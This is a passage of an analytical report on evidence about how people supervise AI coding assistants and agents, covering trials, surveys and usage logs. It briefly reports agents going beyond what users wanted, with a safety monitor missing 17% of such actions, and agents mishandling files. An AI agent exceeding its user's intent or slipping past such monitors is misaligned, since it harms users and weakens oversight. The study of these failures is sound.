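A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some tasks. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the last takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the last task, the trial finds no saving.

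METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, which is plausible given how much the models had improved. But METR based this view on conversations with participants, and its first trial had shown how unreliable such impressions could be. It described its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Users' own estimates are now much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much. This may be because people use AI for tasks, such as building a dashboard, that they would otherwise have considered not worth the time. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust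 their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to give up AI. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for giving an AI model extra training, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the pilot didn't measure how much faster people work with it than without it.

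Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a single study typically used five. They concluded that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting. With so many measures, a vendor can probably find one that makes its product look good, much as Milgrom's salesman reports only the most favourable facts.

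### What people learn while AI writes the code

A programmer who finishes quickly may not understand what the AI has written. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete and correct solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks with Trio as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI.

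In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also ran into fewer errors while working, a median of one compared with three in the other group. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing its errors.

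Some people learned well with the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of its users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
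| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. If a few follow-up questions were enough to preserve learning, a vendor could teach that habit in minutes or build it into the product. ChatGPT and Claude Code already offer learning modes. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

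The quiz measures part of the skill needed to supervise an AI. Shen and Tamkin asked about debugging, reading code and concepts because people need these skills to check AI-written code, and left out questions about writing code. A low score therefore suggests that a programmer would have trouble recognising a faulty solution. However, participants didn't have to decide whether to accept a solution. At work, a programmer could run tests, consult a colleague or ask another AI to review the code. The quiz also couldn't measure automation bias, since someone who understands Trio well may still approve code without reading it.

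All 26 programmers with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time, so an employer who saw only the finished work would have preferred the group with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but acquire different amounts of skill. A manager can't tell from the output which of them would notice a mistake.

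The result is consistent with other controlled experiments. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), these repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate performance while their unaided ability stays the same or declines, although much depends on how people use it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse after they lost access to it. They also asked for help more often when it cost them less, which is a concern if vendors succeed in making AI effortless to use.

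Two details of the Trio study count against the thesis that vendors conceal the need for skill. Participants with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some said they felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding, so users can sometimes see the problem themselves. The study also came from Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow. Anthropic sells a coding agent, yet it publicised evidence that relying on AI can leave people less able to supervise AI.

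### Whether programmers notice insecure code

Insecure code often runs normally, so a user who checks only that a program works will miss the flaw. Security is therefore a good test of a user's skill at supervising an AI assistant.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier trials. In 2023 Perry and colleagues studied 47 students and professionals and found that those using Codex, an early OpenAI model distinct from the company's current agent of the same name, wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. The other two trials were less worrying. Sandoval and colleagues found that Codex increased critical security bugs among 58 students by at most 10%, and Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved security on more complex problems. GitHub Copilot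 is a coding assistant, separate from the office assistant whose advertising the National Advertising Division reviewed.

Mousavi and colleagues ran a new trial with 44 professional developers, again using GitHub Copilot. Each developer did one task with Copilot and another without any AI. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which one the developer could use Copilot for. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other, harder task was to let an application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security as well as whether the code worked.

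| Result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working code for the encrypted connection | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Average time for the encrypted connection | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Working code for the Gmail task | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time for the Gmail task | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions to either task | 0 | 0 |
| Developers who said their solution was insecure, both tasks | 8 of 44 | 3 of 44 |

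Copilot saved a lot of time and doubled the number of working solutions to the Gmail task, but nobody in either condition wrote fully secure code. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the name on the server's security certificate matched the server, so an attacker could impersonate the server.

Few developers recognised that their code was insecure. Fewer did so with Copilot than without it, as Perry's result would predict, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a trial this small could miss a real effect. Mousavi and colleagues counted only people who disagreed that they had solved the task securely, though some who chose the neutral answer may have had doubts too.

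Most of the developers overlooked the flaws even without Copilot, so on this evidence it didn't make careful programmers careless. It may still have increased the risk, because an application that doesn't run can't be attacked, and 12 of the 22 developers failed to get the Gmail task working without Copilot, compared with only two who had it. Copilot doubled the number of programs that were both working and insecure, even though it had no clear effect on how secure each one was. The true increase is probably smaller, since a developer in a real job might have kept trying after the session ended.

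Only seven of the developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. A sixth told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted any server's certificate without checking it, though Copilot advised replacing that part before real use. Copilot corrected the flaw when he asked it to double-check. The seventh developer asked for a security review and received useful recommendations, but finished without following them.

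Mousavi and colleagues then continued 38 saved conversations with one request, that Copilot review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the connection used an outdated or unspecified security standard, and 42% of those in which the program didn't check the server's name. But it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the flaws in the Gmail task. Developers can learn to ask for a review in a few minutes, and doing so would have prevented some of the flaws. Only a developer who already knew about the flaws Copilot missed would have noticed them.

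Vendors could also reduce the need for this skill by making their assistants review security without being asked. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that assistants don't apply security constraints by default and write plausible but incomplete code unless the user directs them otherwise. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), if the user doesn't ask for security, "the generator's default is what ships". Mousavi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old, so newer assistants may well have better defaults. A vendor that says its assistant needs no training is still relying on those defaults being good enough for people who don't know what to ask for.

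### Speed, safety and the seller's claim

Programmers can save time with AI by supervising it poorly. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 minutes with AI, including 15 minutes of reading the AI's code, a programmer who skips the reading finishes in 65 minutes, and the benefit looks larger in a trial that measures only time. METR's first trial partly guarded against this because the developers were submitting their work to projects with strict reviewers. In METR's second trial, some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had used AI.

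None of these trials measured harm. Most participants worked for a few hours at most on code that nobody was going to deploy, except METR's developers, who were doing real work. Usage logs can show how people supervise coding agents over longer periods, but without the random assignment that makes a trial's comparison fair.

The trials also didn't vary what participants heard about the product. To test whether a no-training claim makes people worse at supervising the assistant, researchers could show half of a group of programmers a sales page that says it needs no training, and the other half instructions for checking its work. They would then plant a security flaw in the assistant's code and count how many people in each half caught it. If 30% caught it after the sales page and 40% after the instructions, the trial would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference,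 more than 12 times as many as took part in METR's second trial. The researchers would also need a third group, who saw neither page, to separate the harm done by the claim from the benefit of the instructions.

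## Experiments that vary what users are told or taught

Some experiments vary what people hear about a product by changing its name or description. Others test whether training works, which matters because a seller who understates the need for training does harm only if the training would have worked.

### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems. All five could steer and control speed but required the driver to stay attentive. IIHS told the drivers only the systems' names, not the makes of car, and asked each driver about two names picked at random. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel,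 compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Roughly 800 people answered questions about each name, so chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. The answers also had little to do with the cars' actual abilities. As Digital Trends pointed out, Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, yet fewer people thought this was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot.

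Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent its owners' views. That is a fair point about how people drive after months with the car. But a misleading name matters most before the sale, when few buyers have used the system, so it made sense to survey people who didn't own a Tesla. A better objection is that many of the drivers had probably heard of Autopilot. IIHS left out the brand, but part of the gap may still reflect the product's reputation. An invented name would have avoided this problem.

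IIHS later surveyed about 600 owners of Cadillac, Nissan, Infiniti and Tesla cars who regularly used such systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that owning the car doesn't clear up the confusion. But those owners had chosen their cars, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a system's name. Both surveys also relied on what drivers said, and a driver who thinks it is safe to let go of the wheel may still hold it.

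### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of describing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They made a video for each, all less than five minutes long. One explained how the models generate text, one described the tasks they are good for, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

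In the second of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 604 US adults without specialist computing knowledge to watch one of the videos or none. Every participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving in the area was completely banned.

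Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The rate ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The companion video made people believe more strongly that language models have mental capacities, but it did not make them rely on Theta noticeably more.

The video about how the models work did reduce agreement with self-contradictory answers. Participants who had seen it agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all four groups. But half of these answers were correct, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Participants were generally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as expected, because the questions were chosen to be outside common knowledge. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones.

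This is mildly reassuring about advertising, since a message changed people's beliefs but barely changed their reliance. However, none of the videos was a sales pitch telling people they could use a product without checking it, and such a direct claim might have a larger effect. The video that made people more sceptical was also closer to a lesson than an advertisement.

Using Theta weakened the effect of the companion video. People who watched the video and then worked with Theta rated language models' cognitive abilities at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 for those who gave their ratings before working with it. A belief that an AI agent needs no supervision might fade in the same way, provided users notice the agent's mistakes, but a payment to the wrong bank account is much harder to notice than Theta's contradictions were.

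### People who know less about AI

A vendor's claims may also affect who buys the product. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it.

The table gives the correlations for the first five studies, calculated from the published test statistics. Zero would mean no link, and −1 would mean that receptivity fell in perfect step as knowledge rose.

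| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI products and companies | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
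| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |

Countries differ in many ways besides their knowledge of AI, but the link between knowledge and receptivity persisted when Tully and colleagues adjusted for income, education and life expectancy. Among individuals, knowledge accounted for 5% to 10% of the variation in receptivity in three of the studies and only about 0.5% in the fourth. Among the undergraduates, ten more correct answers on a 25-question test were associated with a receptivity score half a point lower on a five-point scale.

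Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. People who don't know how a computer can write a poem or judge a joke are more likely to feel awe when it does, and awe makes them want to use it. The last two studies, with 1,099 and 1,006 participants, support this explanation. The link was weaker for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities, and in the final study it reversed for those tasks, with people who knew more about AI keener to use it. If this holds in offices, people who understand AI might be keener than others to use an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders, but less keen to use one that writes sympathetic letters to customers.

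Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data on the 401 online workers and found the same overall link as the original paper. But the link came mainly from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. For these, the estimated chance that a person had never used a given tool rose from 50% among people with very low knowledge of AI to 82% among those with very high knowledge. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, which could be due to chance. The link for writing assistants was clearer when he used the original paper's statistical controls instead, so he doesn't treat it as zero.

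Inouzhe Valdes also found that the pattern mostly concerned whether people had ever tried a tool. Less knowledgeable customers may therefore be easier to attract to an unfamiliar product, but may not use it more heavily afterwards. That would make them less valuable to a vendor that charges by usage, and a vendor that depends on renewals would have to keep them after the novelty wore off.

Tully and colleagues advise companies to consider marketing to people who know less about AI, and to emphasise its magic. They also warn that explaining AI may reduce its appeal. This gives sellers a commercial reason not to teach customers about AI, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured what people already knew and did not teach anyone, so they can't show that taking a course makes a customer less interested in buying.

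When Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI. Most people in four other surveys also expected knowledgeable people to want AI more. The research therefore does not show that companies were already seeking out uninformed customers. Executives who read the paper might change their minds. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the question of how far marketers should go in describing AI as magical, since this may lead consumers to overestimate it.

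People who are receptive to AI aren't necessarily bad at supervising it. In the study of 1,000 online participants, people who knew less about AI thought it was less capable and feared it more, which might make them check it more carefully. Among the undergraduates, however, those who knew less tended to choose options that left more to the chatbot. Their five-point scale ran from not using the chatbot, through rewriting or fact-checking its work, to handing in the work as written. The averages don't show how many would have skipped the checking altogether.

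### A short lesson for consultants

If a brief lesson made users better supervisors, a vendor that called training unnecessary would be depriving them of something cheap and useful. The best-known test of such a lesson had a discouraging result. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using OpenAI's GPT-4. On work that suited the model, AI improved performance by as much as 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*

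The researchers also set a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants studied interview comments and financial data, then wrote a memo recommending a course of action and giving reasons. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to use it. Graders judged whether each recommendation was correct. The business school MIT Sloan reports that, compared with working without AI, performance was 13 percentage points lower with GPT-4 alone and 24 points lower among consultants who also received the overview.

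The overview covered both prompt writing and GPT-4's limitations, so the consultants had heard that the model could fail. BCG suspected that the overview had made people overconfident in their use of GPT-4, but cautioned that the result didn't mean all training was ineffective. Alternatively, better prompts may have made the memos more convincing without correcting the reasoning behind them. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) remark in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* that the tool's persuasiveness makes it hard to notice when it doesn't suit a task.

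The difference between the two groups with GPT-4 may also be partly due to chance. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly between two kinds of task and three conditions, about 126 people did this task in each condition. With groups of that size, a gap of 11 points is close to the largest that chance alone could plausibly produce. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the overview failed to prevent mistakes than that it caused more of them.

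GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that business problem. The lesson's failure may still be relevant to vendors' introductory courses. Telling people that a model has limits does not give them practice at recognising wrong answers, and learning to prompt mainly makes them better at operating the model.

### Longer training for physicians

Physicians with much more training have also followed bad advice from AI. In a trial from June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

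*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose recommendations contained no errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the gap in those cases may have been about twice as large, or 28 points.

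The trial is good evidence that a 20-hour course does not eliminate automation bias. It can't show whether the course reduced the bias, because every physician in the trial had taken it. Testing that would require giving the same flawed recommendations to physicians who hadn't taken the course.

An earlier trial illustrates the opposite mistake, trusting the model too little. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians trained to use language models, of whom 58 finished, and compared those who could consult a model with those who could not. Those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. They would probably have done better by copying its answers, so a course that only made them more suspicious could have done harm. Training people to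 supervise a model therefore has to teach them when to accept its answers as well as when to reject them.

In the first trial, even the physicians who received flawed recommendations scored much higher than the physicians without AI in the earlier trial, although the cases may not have been equally difficult. A hospital may be choosing between an AI system that sometimes misleads its staff and no AI at all. Judging by these scores, the AI system could be better for patients.

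IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz and asked whether the car's speed control and steering assistance were active. Half first received a brief explanation of the dashboard symbols. Most people without the explanation struggled to tell when the steering assistance had switched off, while many of those with it got this right. But even they often couldn't explain why it had switched off, and most people in both groups didn't understand what was happening when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead.

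The explanation taught drivers to read a symbol, which helps them supervise the system, but it did not give them a good understanding of when the system would fail. It took far less time than the physicians' course and produced a measurable benefit. A short lesson may work best when it covers one specific signal that the user will see again.

These experiments tested people soon after the lesson or on a single set of cases, so they provide little evidence of how long any benefit lasts. The benefits of practice might last longer than those of a lecture. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with work on an application containing a chatbot. According to the paper, researchers have done little to evaluate automation bias at this stage of medical training.

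### Should better design replace training?

Safety engineers would find the weak results of training unsurprising. They prefer removing a hazard or putting a barrier in front of it to relying on warnings and training, which depend on people remembering what they were told and paying attention every time. A guard on a saw protects a tired worker as well as an alert one. On this view, vendors should try to make AI products that people can use safely without training, and a no-training claim may describe a worthwhile aim.

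Holding payments to new bank accounts would probably have saved the wholesaler its money, even with an untrained temp. A course on invoice fraud would have helped only if the temp had taken it and remembered it at the right moment.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with AI-trained physicians, which tested a design of this kind. The 72 physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic-light and numerical rating of each recommendation, supplied by three other language models. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

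The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to check, which the 20-hour course could not do. But if all the models made the same mistake, the light could make physicians less likely to catch it. Suppose the light turned red for 80% of errors, and a physician checked 90% of red cases and 10% of green ones. She would catch 74% of the errors, compared with 30% if she had checked 30% of all cases without a light. However, her chance of catching an error marked green would fall from 30% to 10%. She would need to know that a green light can be wrong, which a vendor would have to teach her or show on the screen.

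Design may also change how people use a system even when they don't understand how it works. In some cars, the steering assistance stays on when the driver adjusts the wheel, which is called shared steering. In others, it switches off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-off in situations most drivers would find unnerving. Most owners in every group believed their cars allowed shared steering, so the difference probably didn't come from knowing how the system worked. The researchers suggest that drivers hesitate to intervene if they have to switch the system back on each time. But owners of different makes may also differ in how cautious they are.

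*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on it.

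*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the full source text, retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model as aids for checking answers that an AI tool had extracted from documents. The explanations let people assess the answers quickly, but also led them to trust the tool too much and notice fewer errors. A vendor that sincerely adds explanations to make its product easier to supervise could therefore make supervision worse.

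These results support the engineers' preference for design only where somebody has tested the design. They also support the main reply, that a seller shouldn't drop training until the design has made it unnecessary. Boeing promised airlines short training years before the 737 MAX had finished its flight tests. An AI vendor would make a similar mistake by advertising that anyone can use its agent because it shows explanations, without checking whether the explanations help untrained users catch more errors.

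Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that to trust a system to the right degree, a person needs either an accurate idea of how well it performs, which training can provide, or an understandable display of its abilities, which is a matter of design. The paper also recommends stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database. A vendor could follow this advice by letting untrained staff draft emails freely but requiring a qualified person to release payments. A single no-training slogan for the whole product would then hide the fact that the claim might be true for drafting but false for payments.

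The traffic-light trial doesn't settle whether design can replace training, because all 72 physicians had already received some training. A vendor could test this for its own product by planting errors in the agent's work and comparing how trained and untrained staff review it with the same warnings and controls. If the untrained staff caught as many errors and wrongly rejected no more good work, the vendor would have solid evidence that users don't need training, at least for that version of the product and that kind of work.

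## Logs and field studies of people supervising coding agents

Experiments on supervision usually last an hour or two, but people who use coding agents supervise them for months. Unlike simpler coding assistants, coding agents run commands and work through many steps alone. Vendors can see from their logs how people's supervision changes with practice, while outside researchers mostly have to ask developers what they do or watch them work.

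### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic has published the most detailed records of people supervising a coding agent, taken from its own agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. The user can turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, and can interrupt it at any time.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the work it does between receiving a message and stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

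Anthropic thinks experienced users have learned to supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each action beforehand. This could be a real skill, because someone who has to approve every harmless step has less attention left for a harmful one.

The figures could also reflect growing complacency. The Decoder concluded from them that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were spread evenly, new users would interrupt at least once in about 19% of sessions and experienced users in about 31%. Experienced users would then let more than two-thirds of their sessions run uninterrupted, including some in which they hadn't approved the individual steps.

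A third possibility is that dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 1,000 people try an agent, 200 who always use auto-approve and 800 who never do, and none of them ever changes how they work. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second reach 750 sessions, 120 of the remaining 280 people use auto-approve. The rate has risen from 20% to 43% without anyone becoming more skilled or more careless. Anthropic could check for this by following only the people who eventually reached 750 sessions, starting from their first.

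Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input, and newcomers may use auto-approve less because they haven't changed the default setting yet.

### Why logs cannot show whether an interruption was right

A log shows that a user stopped the agent, but not what the agent would have done next. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 turns. Two users who each interrupt 90 turns have the same 9% interruption rate, but one who interrupts at random will stop four or five of the bad turns, while a skilled supervisor might stop 45.

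Users' reasons for interrupting provide limited evidence. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some of these users may just have been impatient. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Mistakes that users miss are even harder to study. If a user accepts code with a bug, the log looks the same as if the code had been correct, and the bug may not cause problems until months later.

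Records of which code people keep come closer to showing their judgement. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, links each session to the code the user later saved in the project's history. Only about 60% of the agents' code survived. Users evidently don't accept everything, but they may have discarded working code or kept code with bugs.

Users may also intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate would probably not have risen if the staff had just stopped paying attention. The doubling is approximate because Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic also found signs of improvement in customers' sessions, where the share spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33%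 to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder points out that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar arguments. All three companies can earn more when customers delegate more. Anthropic's evidence includes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, which has since been replaced, could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but only with a 50% success rate. Users who can't tell which results are wrong have good reason to delegate shorter tasks.

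Anthropic also advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The advice suits a company that sells agents, but research on how people respond to approval requests partly supports it.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. The figure doesn't prove that users are tired or careless, because if 98% of the requested actions were harmless, a careful user would accept an even higher share.

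Developers' own accounts are more informative. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate how careful they are, so fewer may read requests carefully than these figures suggest.

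However, 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. Giving dangerous requests more scrutiny than harmless ones would be calibrated trust, provided users can tell the two apart.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the user had approved a request that didn't make its effects clear, and a few involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Every report describes something that went wrong, so the numbers don't show how often letting an agent act without asking is harmless.

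Even developers who check code carefully may pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any sign of it in the finished code.

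Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't show that hearing about problems makes people careless, but it suggests that a vendor couldn't rely on warnings about past problems to make users read requests before approving them.

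In the same survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervisory activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. A buyer who hears only that agents save work may not plan for the effort of supervising them.

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether to allow risky actions. In testing, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from staff use of Claude Code and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the test left out any that nobody noticed.

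Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but says it can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The company named the older setting that removes every permission request "dangerously-skip-permissions". The name and the published miss rate are evidence against the idea that Anthropic hides the need for supervision from programmers. However, the miss rate appears in an engineering article, and it is unclear how many users read it.

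### Whether users need expertise

A vendor might also claim that non-programmers can build software with an agent. Anthropic tested a similar claim on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow would count as an expert, even if they had never used the script's programming language.

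When the user seemed to be a novice, 15% of sessions succeeded with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% when the user seemed to be at intermediate level or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Having a programming job mattered much less than knowing the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations succeeded 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. These results support the claim that users don't need to be programmers, but not that they need no expertise. Most of the benefit of expertise came with moderate knowledge of the task, so a buyer might not need to hire an expert.

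Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, which may have exaggerated the link between them. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people may have looked more expert when a session was going well. But a user's statement that the work was right could count as evidence of success, so a session in which a novice happily accepted faulty code might have been rated successful. That would make the gap between novices and experts look smaller than it was.

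### Accepting code without understanding it

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, looked more directly at whether developers understand the code they accept. They surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, about their use of AI coding tools. They also watched 14 developers use their own tools to build a small application in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, then interviewed them.

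All but one of the survey respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Almost any experienced programmer could probably say the same about a colleague's code. The survey didn't cover human-written code, so it can't show whether AI makes the problem worse.

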